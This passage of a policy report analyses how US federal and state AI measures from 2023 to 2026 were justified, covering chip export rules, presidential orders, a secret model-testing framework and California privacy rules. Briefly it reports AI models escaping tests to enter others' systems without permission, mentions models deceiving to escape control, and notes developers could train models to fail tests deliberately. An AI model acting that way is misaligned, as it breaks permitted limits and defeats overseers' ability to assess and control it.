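The framework at first appeared to have support in both parties, according to *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a February note by the law firm Clifford Chance. The note also said that Biden's officials had consulted the incoming administration.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the AI Diffusion Rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply and before the comment period closed. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Under Secretary Kessler told staff not to enforce it, and BIS promised to publish a formal repeal and, later, a replacement. The press release contained no estimate of the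 innovation saved or of any added risk to security.

The government's regulatory agenda then listed the repeal as "Other Significant", the label for rules that matter but fall below the economic threshold, by then $100 million a year. If that label was right, the burdens BIS complained of were fairly small. Officials may have copied the label from the framework, whose identification number the entry reuses. Either way, the label is not a sign that anyone had added up the effects.

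Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, whether the press release was a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to both houses and the GAO before it takes effect, with a copy of any cost-benefit analysis. Congress then has 60 days to use a fast procedure to strike the rule down.

Commerce replied in January 2026 that the press release was only the first step in a longer process. It relied on a test that the federal appeals court in Washington uses to decide when an agency's action is final. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on May 12, rejects most of this. GAO noted that the court's test determines when a private party can sue, which is a different question from when Congress may review a rule. It separated the two things that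 BIS had announced:

- The repeal was not final. BIS had taken none of the steps needed to repeal the framework, and the webpage and PDF versions of the press release did not even agree on whether it had "announced" or "initiated" one.
- The order not to enforce was final. It applied to every exporter from that day on, BIS had not asked for comments or called it a draft, and it suspended duties that companies would otherwise have had. It was therefore a rule, and BIS should have sent it to Congress.

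GAO cannot force an agency to comply, and BIS had not submitted the press release by the time of the decision. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record under the title *U.S. Government Accountability Office Opinion Letter*. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the framework was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and that the government has five years to pursue a violation. A company that ignored the framework on BIS's instructions was therefore taking a small legal risk.

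The suspension may also have opened an unintended gap. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters need a license to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that a lapse of about 18 months may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a license, and that Trump administration officials disputed whether the gap had ever existed. One plausible cause is that BIS had rewritten the older license requirement when it extended licensing worldwide, so an order to ignore the new text could seem to suspend the old requirement too. Anyone setting a baseline for the suspension would have had to ask which rules still applied to Chinese subsidiaries without the framework.

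### Selling chips to China

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 has about the same processing performance as the H100, with more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the decision into a final rule in January. BIS would now judge applications for such chips one by one, where before it had presumed that it would refuse them. The exporter has to certify that:

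- sales to China will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that American buyers need
- shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half the number of the same chip shipped to American customers
- the buyer will screen its users and keep out unauthorized ones
- an independent American laboratory will test each shipment

BIS again called the rule significant, again used the 2018 act to skip public comment, and again estimated only paperwork. It expected 100 more applications and 28.3 more hours of work, but at its own figure of 29.7 minutes per application, the total should be 49.5 hours. The mistake is trivial, but outsiders can find it only because BIS published both inputs. BIS published no inputs for the rule's main effects, and did not estimate sales, the cost of the laboratory tests or how much the chips might help the Chinese military. It exempted the rule from President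 Trump's limits on new regulation because its "primary direct benefit is to improve national security", but did not estimate that benefit.

The two rules are hard to reconcile. In January 2025 BIS wrote that exporting even small quantities of advanced chips to countries of concern posed significant risks to national security. A year later, BIS could license up to 100,000 H200s for China if American customers had bought 200,000. That is twice India's default allocation for three years under the framework. BIS did not explain why its view of the risk had changed, though it may have had good reasons, such as that Chinese developers who depend on American chips are less likely to help Huawei improve. Under a 2009 Supreme Court decision, *FCC v. Fox*, an agency that contradicts its own earlier findings normally has to explain the change in court, but the 2018 act rules out such court challenges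 to export rules.

As one of its conditions, BIS also required proof that sales to China would not delay American orders, which makes sense only if chips are scarce. If they are, the framework would have cost Nvidia much less than critics claimed.

BIS sent OIRA a draft replacement for the framework in 2026 and then withdrew it. BIS never published the draft, so the public did not see whatever it had written about costs and benefits.

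The administration tightened the controls again in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) introduces an interim final rule that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the use of chips that they cannot buy, through data centers in other countries, as Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, also reports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the main changes, which took effect on November 19:

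- Exporters need a license to supply data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries.
- The license requirements that applied before the framework to several groups of countries are back.
- Exporters need a license for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to an American company.

All five countries were in the framework's middle group. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expects much closer scrutiny of sales to foreign data centers. The administration thus restored part of what it had called counterproductive. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive. The announcement explains the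 rule's purpose in three paragraphs and gives no estimate of costs or benefits.

Between January 2025 and January 2026, BIS analyzed its loosening of export controls no better than its tightening. It published a figure of 800 submissions for the framework and one of 28.3 hours for the sales to China, but no figure for the framework's suspension. The suspension was the least transparent of the three actions because it omitted even the standard paragraphs on rulemaking.

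### The case for the exemption

Smugglers and foreign governments would also read a published analysis. To estimate how many chips will leak through each country, BIS would have to name the countries with weak customs services and say how it knows, which could embarrass partners and expose intelligence sources. A table ranking smuggling routes by probability would also help people trying to evade the rule.

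If BIS had proposed the caps and taken comments for 60 days, every country in the middle group would have had a reason to stockpile chips before the caps took effect. The framework avoided this by counting exports against the caps from the day it took effect, four months before companies had to comply, which BIS could do only because the rule was already law. Delay can also do irreversible harm if thieves copy model weights in the meantime.

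Publishing a cost estimate can also weaken the government's bargaining position. Both administrations wanted to trade access to chips for promises. Biden's offered larger allocations to governments that gave assurances, and Trump's preferred separate deals. On the day of the press release, Nvidia announced that it would sell 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a Saudi state-owned company. If BIS had just published an estimate that refusing Saudi Arabia would cost American companies $5 billion, Saudi negotiators would have known how much the US government wanted the sale.

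These are good reasons to keep some things secret, but they don't justify everything BIS withheld. A rough total of the cost to American companies, or a break-even figure, would have revealed nothing about spies or smuggling routes. BIS had already published its ranking of countries, which offended partners, and its 12-month target, which showed rivals how far behind it meant to keep them. The need for speed can justify skipping comments before a rule takes effect, but it doesn't justify publishing no analysis afterwards. BIS had also studied the framework with other agencies for a year, and it could have given the sensitive parts of an analysis to congressional committees in a classified annex.

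Buyers have no reason to stockpile before a rule that makes buying easier, so the need for speed cannot justify skipping public comment on the sales to China. The trade negotiations with Beijing at the time might justify it, but the President had announced the decision five weeks before BIS published the rule, so skipping comment could protect little.

### The four questions

1. **Was an analysis required?** At least the shorter assessment, for the framework and for the rule on sales to China. Each would have needed the full analysis if its yearly effect reached the threshold, as it very plausibly did. The 2018 act removed public comment, the small-business analysis and ordinary court review, but not the duty under the 1993 order. BIS suspended the framework without any of these steps.
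2. **Did it state assumptions about the probability of a catastrophe, the loss, and how far the rule would reduce the risk?** No. BIS called the possible loss from stolen weights extreme and put no figure on it. Its nearest approach to a claim about effectiveness was the 12-month lag, which describes computing power and not danger.
3. **Did outsiders contest those assumptions?** They contested what they took BIS to be assuming about scarce chips, foreign suppliers, smuggling and the importance of computing power. This was the best-informed argument over any of the American measures, but people on each side had to supply their own numbers, and some of those came from companies with chips to sell.
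4. **Did the measure change as a result?** It changed repeatedly, but for other reasons. A new president suspended it, negotiations loosened the limits on China, and a scandal preceded the tightening in November 2026. The industry's objections reappear in the May 2025 press release as assertions, without evidence that officials had tested them.

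## Presidential orders and voluntary agreements on advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

The 1993 order on cost-benefit analysis applied to BIS's AI rules, though BIS published very little about their effects. The order does not apply to what a president signs. Between 2023 and 2026, Presidents Biden and Trump made much of the federal policy on the dangers of advanced AI through executive orders and agreements with companies, and nobody had to publish an analysis of those.

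### Why an order needs no analysis

The 1993 order covers regulations, which it defines as general statements that an agency intends to have the force of law. The President is not an agency, so presidential orders don't need a regulatory impact analysis. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a president doesn't have to take public comments either. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* describes such orders as directives to officials in the executive branch, and notes that the budget office issues a budgetary impact analysis for each one. Those analyses cover federal money, not costs to companies or lives saved.

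An order usually can't impose a duty on a company until an agency writes a rule, which the agency must then assess. The 1993 order therefore applied when BIS proposed quarterly reports under Biden's order. But agencies can often carry out an order without a rule. They can publish guidance, as the budget office did in its 2020 memo on AI, M-21-06, invite companies to cooperate, or instruct a single company. The 1993 order requires no analysis of any of these actions. In 2026 the Trump administration relied mainly on invitations and instructions to deal with the dangers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

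### Biden's commitments and order, 2023

The first federal measures on frontier models were promises made by seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in July 2023 and by eight more in September. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), committed companies to having people inside and outside the firm test their models for misuse and other dangers until regulations on the same issues took effect. Promises about particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the company's existing best. The standard therefore differed for every company, and nobody had to decide at what point a model becomes dangerous. Under the commitments, a firm with a weak model had to test a slightly better one that posed no new danger, while a leading firm could release any number of models as strong as its current best without testing them.

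Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on October 30, 2023. He gave governing AI "the highest urgency," citing how quickly its abilities were advancing. The harms he listed in the opening paragraph were mostly familiar, such as fraud, discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs, with risks to national security last.

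His view of catastrophic risk is clearest in a definition. A "dual-use foundation model" was a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Biden gave three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
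- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, for powerful cyberattacks
- escaping human control through deception

A model met the definition in Biden's order even if its developer had added safeguards, so he was assuming that users might get around them. That assumption is reasonable, and readers could dispute it because he had published it. But he did not define "substantially" or "serious", or estimate how likely any of the three risks was.

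Biden also set numerical thresholds for reporting. Until the Commerce Department set its own, companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Biden must have thought that a biological model could be as worrying as a general one after far less training, but he did not explain why he set its threshold a thousand times lower.

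Biden asked for some of the evidence after he had acted. Under the order, the Commerce Department studied models whose weights anyone can download, took public comments, and concluded in July 2024 that it did not have enough evidence to justify restricting them. The order also led to a study of AI and biological weapons by the National Academies, which advise the government on science. It found that existing AI tools could help design toxins and similar molecules but not a new virus. This was useful evidence on one of Biden's three examples, but the study came out in March 2025, after the order had been revoked.

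### The revocation and the January 2025 order

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order along with 77 other presidential actions, giving reasons for the list as a whole but none for this item. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to sustain American dominance in AI and described some existing policies as barriers to innovation. According to the text on the legal database CounselStack, the order required three of his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and prepare an action plan. They had to check whether each measure conflicted with the new policy or stood in its way, but not how it affected the probability of a disaster.

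Officials then asked the public what the plan should contain and received more than 10,000 comments. In the plan, published in July 2025, they acknowledged that frontier models might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and recommended that the government test for these risks. The administration thus kept much of Biden's list of dangers but dropped the duty to report on them. In December 2025 Trump signed another order, against state AI laws. He thought these laws were too burdensome and too varied, but did not quantify the burden.

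Two presidents reached opposite conclusions about Biden's order in less than 15 months. The texts don't show whether Trump thought that a disaster was very unlikely, that reports would do little to prevent one, or that the danger was worth accepting for faster progress. Forecasts of epidemics would help test the first view, and the record of other reporting duties would help test the second. The third is partly a value judgement that voters could assess for themselves.

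### The order of June 2026

Officials changed their approach after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws (Coleman, *Coleman's AI Policy Update*, 2026). Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous to release publicly, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). Trump was about to sign an order on such models on May 21, 2026, but then refused. He said he did not want to "get in the way" of the American lead (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026).

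Trump signed the executive order on June 2. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) reports that the text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on May 22. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had asked developers for 90 days of access to their models before release. The final text asked for up to 30 days.

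In the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave agencies 60 days to do two things:

1. **Create a classified test** of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, would then decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model".
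2. **Design a voluntary framework with developers.** Under it, developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" that would also get it early, so that they could strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. Press reports usually describe them as a period before public release, but the public might wait considerably longer. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory license.

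He justified the order by saying that advanced AI makes the country stronger but raises "new national security considerations". He did not say what an attack might cost, how likely one was, or how much 30 days of testing would help. He also addressed a narrower danger than Biden had. As worded, the order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens.

The government also acted outside the voluntary program. Ten days after the signing, BIS used its export powers against Anthropic, which had to take Mythos 5 and the related public model Fable 5 offline. Later in June, at the government's request, OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to trusted partners, and officials approved each partner. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai describes these events in its account of the new policy, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). BIS had no duty to analyze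 the effects of its instruction to Anthropic, although taking two leading models off the market may well have cost more than many rules that require a full analysis.

### The framework that officials kept private

On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework was complete. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House would not reveal what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day officials showed it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and a few others, and said they would not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it was still secret in September.

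According to leaked details in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers only closed-weight models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

Comparing what the public could see under Biden's order with what it can see now shows how much more is secret:

| Subject | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order and framework, 2026 |
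|---|---|---|
| Dangers that count | Published: weapons, cyberattacks, escape from human control | Cyber abilities in the order; "national security risks" in leaks |
| Threshold | Published: 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | Secret, decided by the NSA's director |
| Test | The company's own, with results reported in confidence | A classified benchmark |
| Models with open weights | Included | Excluded, according to leaks |
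| Effect of meeting the threshold | The company must report | The company may give up to 30 days of access |

The public can therefore learn who judges a model and roughly what kind of ability they look for, but not how capable a model must be before officials consider it too dangerous. Officials also have not published which findings would lead them to ask for a delayed or limited release. The second gap is probably more serious, because officials showed in June that they will do more than test models.

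There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Developers could train a model to fail it on purpose, and a list of the flaws that the NSA uses as test questions would help attackers. But officials could describe the threshold in a sentence without revealing any of the questions, for example as the ability to break into a well-defended network without expert help.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling", according to Fortune (2026). Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about the program. Smaller and open-source developers feared that customers would come to prefer models with the government's approval, according to a second Fortune article (2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said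 that companies could hardly refuse to take part once the White House saw a security risk in a model. If she is right, the framework has much of the effect of a regulation but stays outside the 1993 order because it is called voluntary.

### The September order and accord

Trump signed another order on September 29, 2026. It replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal documents, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the new official term refers broadly to AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The change could confuse readers looking in later federal documents for an official view of the danger from those far more capable systems.

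The accord came the same day. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI, and posted its two pages on his social network. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that each company promised:

1. internal controls on a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and hacking that nobody intended
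2. an internal team to check that these controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check the same thing
4. an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems

Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The companies had recent reasons to promise controls on hacking. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a wire report, says the summit followed suggestions by technology executives to slow AI development or risk losing control of it. The signatories give milder reasons in the accord itself, namely to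 build trust with customers and the public and to ensure "a safe future for everyone".

The accord's weak point is its standard, because the outside auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer designs a filter to block half of all requests for help with nerve agents. If it does, it works as intended, and the auditor has nothing to report. To know whether half is enough, someone would have to estimate how many dangerous requests there are and what would happen if one succeeded. The accord leaves that to each company, and the auditors report to the board, not the public.

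The signatories also wrote that it might make sense over time to turn the promises into "laws or regulations". Only regulations would require an assessment of costs and benefits.

### The task force

A White House task force on AI adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. It has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to consider how the government should handle the technology. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that it commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel from outside government. The study will cover three areas:

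- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technology with both peaceful and military uses
- control of models and accountability for them

This is the administration's best opportunity so far to publish its assumptions. The council is subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which generally requires advisory panels to make their reports public. It could give sourced ranges for the probability of a large cyberattack or epidemic, which outsiders could then criticize. But nobody has told it to estimate anything, so it could instead discuss the risks only in general terms. Either way, the study will come after the decisions it might have informed, as the National Academies' report did under Biden.

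### Whether there was time

The strongest defense of acting without analysis is that the danger was growing faster than anyone could analyze it. A full impact analysis can take a year or more, even before OIRA reviews it. Anthropic released Fable 5 soon after Trump signed the June order, while officials were still designing the framework. Coleman notes that developers kept working at their usual pace. If the government had spent 2026 estimating the benefits of early access, the models it worried about would have been in use before it finished.

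This argument is convincing against the full procedure but much less convincing against a page of assumptions. A nearly final text of the June order existed at least 11 days before Trump signed it, and officials had another 60 days to write the framework. Revoking Biden's order was not an emergency. Presidents have a similar duty even when they send troops into hostilities without a declaration of war. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires them to tell Congress why within 48 hours and to estimate how large and how long the involvement will be. These reports are often vague, but nobody has shown that the duty slows presidents down.

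For the June order, a page would have been enough to show what the choice between 30 and 90 days depends on. Suppose that developers release 12 covered models a year, and that every 30 days of delay costs $100 million per model. Access for 30 days then costs $1.2 billion a year, and access for 90 days costs $3.6 billion. The White House once put the damage from NotPetya, a cyberattack in 2017, at about $10 billion. The table shows how often early access would have to prevent an attack of a given size to be worth its cost:

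| Damage from one attack | 30 days of access | 90 days of access |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | One every 8 years | One every 3 years |
| $100 billion | One every 83 years | One every 28 years |
| $1 trillion | One every 830 years | One every 280 years |

Someone who expects an attack like NotPetya about once a decade, and sees no other danger, should reject both periods, because even perfect prevention would not cover the cost. Support for the order then depends on believing that AI will make such attacks larger or more frequent. The $100 million figure is invented and may be far too high. If developers hand over a model while they are still finishing their own tests, early access causes hardly any delay, and even 90 days might cost almost nothing. The companies know how much of the time would be real delay and may well have told the White House before it settled on 30 days, but the public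 cannot check.

A short statement has its own weaknesses. Officials could choose numbers that support the decision, as Wagner found at EPA, and for an order they would not have to reply to critics. The statement could also become a formality, like the lines about paperwork in BIS's AI rules. But it would give critics something definite to dispute, and an economist could write it in a few days, so urgency doesn't explain why the decisions lacked one.

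### What critics have asked for

Critics in 2026 have mostly asked to see the framework and its criteria. 高 reports that before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask how it evaluates models and on what basis it had restricted Anthropic's. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the framework published.

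The companies' proposals would go further. According to 高, Anthropic wants compulsory tests and government power to block dangerous releases, OpenAI wants Congress to set a single national standard, and Google suggests that an independent body, backed by industry and overseen by the government, verify voluntary audits. Any of these could make the criteria clearer, but none would by itself require the government to publish its estimate of the risk.

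Proposals to publish a statement of assumptions with an executive order or voluntary accord are hard to find. Winter and colleagues came closest in 2023, but they asked only for analysis of agency rules. The senators' question about how officials evaluate models could lead to such a statement, since a serious answer would have to explain what officials expect a covered model to do and how often.

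### The four questions

1. **Was an analysis required?** No. Presidents are outside the 1993 order, and so are voluntary frameworks, accords and instructions to a single company. Only the rules that agencies wrote to carry out the orders came under it.
2. **Did it state assumptions about the probability of a catastrophe, the loss, and how far the rule would reduce the risk?** No. Biden described three dangers and published a threshold for computation. Trump gave reasons about innovation in 2025 and national security in 2026, and the threshold under his June order is classified.
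3. **Did outsiders contest those assumptions?** They had no estimates to contest. Senators, researchers and smaller companies objected to the secrecy of the criteria, which is an earlier step in the same argument.
4. **Did the measure change as a result?** There is no sign of it. The period of access fell from 90 days to 30 before anyone outside government and industry could comment on the reasons, and officials kept the framework private despite the complaints.

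## State rules in California and New York

State agencies usually have to publish an impact analysis before they regulate AI, but state legislatures, like presidents, don't. The agency that wrote California's rules on automated decisions about consumers had to publish a full analysis first. The California and New York laws on catastrophic AI risk didn't need one because legislators wrote them.

### California's requirement

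A California agency must write a "standardized regulatory impact assessment" for any rule with an economic impact above $50 million in a 12-month period. It sends the assessment to the state's Department of Finance, whose economists comment on it. The agency must then include the assessment, a summary of the comments and any replies in the file available to the public during the rule's comment period. Outsiders therefore see an official critique early, whereas they see OIRA's exchanges with a federal agency only after that agency has published the rule.

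The requirement emphasizes costs more than benefits. Agencies summarize their estimates on a state form. According to a note on the form, rulemaking law encourages agencies to estimate the dollar value of benefits but does not require it.

Voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency in November 2020 through a ballot measure that told it to write rules on 21 topics. In 2024 the agency drafted a package that would require businesses to:

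- tell consumers before using automated technology to make or help make certain decisions about them, explain the results on request, and in many cases let them opt out
- weigh the risks to privacy before certain uses of personal data
- have their cybersecurity audited every year
- follow updated versions of existing privacy rules

The draft covered decisions about jobs or loans, profiling for targeted advertising, and some uses of personal data to train AI.

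### How the economists estimated costs and benefits

*Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), prepared for the California Privacy Protection Agency, estimates the first-year cost at $3.5 billion, almost all of it staff and contractor time. The agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) breaks the cost down into $2.0 billion for audits, $835 million for automated decisions, $369 million for the updates and $207 million for risk assessments. It puts the number of businesses under the rules at 52,326.

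The economists put the benefits at $1.5 billion in 2027 and $66.3 billion in 2036. They calculated them in four steps:

1. They took the losses that Californians reported to the FBI from seven kinds of cybercrime between 2016 and 2023, such as ransomware and fraudulent business emails.
2. They projected these losses forward, to $2.4 billion in 2027 and $105.2 billion in 2036.
3. They multiplied the losses by five, assuming that victims report only 20% of them.
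4. They assumed that the audits and risk assessments would prevent 12.6% of the total.

For 2036, $105.2 billion × 5 × 12.6% gives the $66.3 billion.

The 12.6% comes from an IBM survey of companies that had suffered data breaches. Breaches cost that much more than average at companies far out of compliance with existing security rules. Behnke and colleagues called this a conservative proxy for the effect of the new rules. But IBM compared the cost of a breach at different companies, which doesn't show how much a new audit would reduce the number of breaches or their cost.

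None of the $66.3 billion comes from the rules on automated decisions. The economists found no data for valuing what those rules would achieve, so they described the benefits in words, mainly more control over personal information and less discrimination. The part of the package that dealt most directly with AI therefore had a large cost and no benefit figure. The economists could still have calculated a break-even point. By the agency's figures, this part would have cost about $2.5 billion over ten years, so its benefits would have had to average roughly $6.50 a year for each of California's 39 million people. Readers could then have judged whether the right to refuse an automated decision is worth that much.

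### What the finance department noticed

The California Department of Finance (2024) replied on September 20 that it generally agreed with the method but found several results odd. The economists had described a $6 billion rise in state revenue as 0.3%, which would mean that California collects about $2 trillion a year, when the correct figure was 2% to 3%. They had also called a 5.5% fall in investment "small" and then projected a rise of almost 36% by 2036. The department asked them to explain both results.

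It didn't question the growth of cybercrime, the 20% or the 12.6%. Yet the savings on cybercrime probably produced the strange investment figures, since Behnke and colleagues named those savings as the main reason investment recovers.

### The error in the growth rate

The California Chamber of Commerce hired two consultants to check the assessment. One of them, Michael Genest, had run the Department of Finance. Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, found that the economists had calculated growth one way and applied it another.

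Losses from corporate data breaches grew by about 529% from 2016 to 2023. Behnke and colleagues divided this by eight years to get 66% a year, then projected future losses by compounding at that rate. The correct compound rate is 30% a year, which produces 529% growth over the seven years. At 66% a year, losses would have grown 35-fold over that period, but they grew about sixfold.

Correcting the growth rates reduces reported losses in 2036 from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion. The two consultants put the resulting savings at $6.7 billion, about a tenth of the official figure. Their own numbers give $5.8 billion, so they seem to have made a small error too. Anyone can find both errors because the agency published the formula.

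They also attacked the other steps:

- The 20% comes from victims of one ransomware group, but ransomware caused only 1% of the reported losses in 2023. It also measures the share of crimes reported, not the share of money lost.
- The baseline implies that businesses would lose $523 billion in 2036 and do little to protect themselves.
- One study in the bibliography found no evidence that strong audits led to fewer successful attacks. Behnke and colleagues had cited the same study because it linked good audits to better management of risk.

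By a rough calculation, reported losses would total about $40 billion over ten years if they grow steadily to the corrected $9.2 billion in 2036. If victims report only a fifth of their losses, the full total would be about $200 billion. To help identify which of these points matters most, the table shows how much of the loss the rules would have to prevent to cover the cost of the whole package, both as drafted and as the agency adopted it in 2025.

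| Share of losses that victims report | 2024 draft ($9.7 billion over ten years) | Final rules ($4.8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 24% | 12% |

The arithmetic error was huge but did not by itself reverse the conclusion. If the 12.6% and the 20% are right, even the draft passes comfortably. If victims report most of what they lose, the draft fails and the final rules only just pass. There was little evidence for either percentage, and a better estimate of either would have been more useful than the economists' projections of jobs and investment.

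Genest and Williams were less precise about costs, which they thought the economists had understated. They argued that counting employee benefits and overtime would add at least 30% to wages, raising first-year costs by more than $1 billion. Counting companies outside California that sell into the state might add several billion more. They also objected that the economists had included the cost of opt-out software but not the cost of staff to make decisions by hand for everyone who opted out. This criticism seems fair, since a company with many opt-outs would bear that staffing cost every year.

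Their largest claim was about innovation. They took a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise world output by 7%, calculated that this would be worth $400 billion a year to California by 2036, and warned that slowing even a small part of it would cost tens of billions. But they didn't estimate how much the rules would slow that growth. Like the loss from a $1 trillion disaster, the $400 billion is the amount at stake and doesn't measure the effect of the rule.

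### How the cost estimate fell

The agency formally proposed the rules on November 22, 2024, and took comments until February 19, 2025. On May 1, its board voted for a much narrower draft. According to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025), the new draft would cut businesses' first-year costs by about $2.25 billion, or 64%. The cut for the automated-decision rules would be 83%. The board adopted the rules on July 24, and they took effect on January 1, 2026.

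The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains the cuts. The rules on automated decisions now apply only to technology that replaces or largely replaces human judgment, and only when a business uses it for a significant decision about someone. They no longer cover targeted advertising or AI training. The agency removed the definition of "artificial intelligence" and staggered the start of the audits over several years.

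The table compares the ten-year costs. The figures for the draft use the midpoints of the agency's ranges for yearly costs after the first year, and they add up to the agency's published total.

| Part of the package | 2024 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $6.2 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Automated decisions | $2.5 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Risk assessments | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
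| Updates to existing rules | $0.4 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |

Some of this saving exists only in the estimate. Existing law requires reasonable security, so the agency decided that all businesses should already be using a standard security framework, which makes an audit 30% quicker. Its new baseline applies that reduction to every business, whereas the draft applied it only to businesses that did use a framework. If the agency's other change, a 25% cut in audit hours, is counted first, it accounts for about $1.5 billion of the saving. The remaining $1.2 billion or so, a quarter of the whole reduction, comes from the new baseline and the later start.

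If businesses already protect their data well, the audits will also prevent less crime, but the agency didn't lower the benefits to match. European Commission staff had done the same with the AI Act. Genest and Williams had seen a similar problem in California's draft. The economists behind the draft's estimates had assumed that risk assessments would hardly change what businesses do when they counted the costs, but had credited the assessments with large savings when they counted the benefits.

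The saving on automated decisions depends on the assumption that 10% of the covered businesses, or 5,233, use such technology for significant decisions. The agency based this figure on its "knowledge and expertise" and cited no data. The Commission had also settled on about 10% for the share of AI that is high-risk, with no better evidence.

### The benefits that grew

Although the agency had narrowed the rules, its estimate of their ten-year benefits rose from $186 billion to $282 billion. The agency explained that savings would keep growing once the audits were fully in place, but a simpler reason seems to be that the ten-year period moved from 2027–2036 in the draft to 2028–2037 in the final rules. That change drops a year worth $1.5 billion and adds one worth $111 billion, which would bring the draft's total to about $295 billion. The slower start of the audits plausibly explains why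 the final estimate is lower than that.

The $111 billion also shows that the agency kept the high growth rates, because corrected rates would give less than $10 billion for 2037. If losses fall by 12.6%, a $111 billion reduction implies that California businesses would otherwise lose about $880 billion to seven kinds of cybercrime that year, about a fifth of the state's 2024 output.

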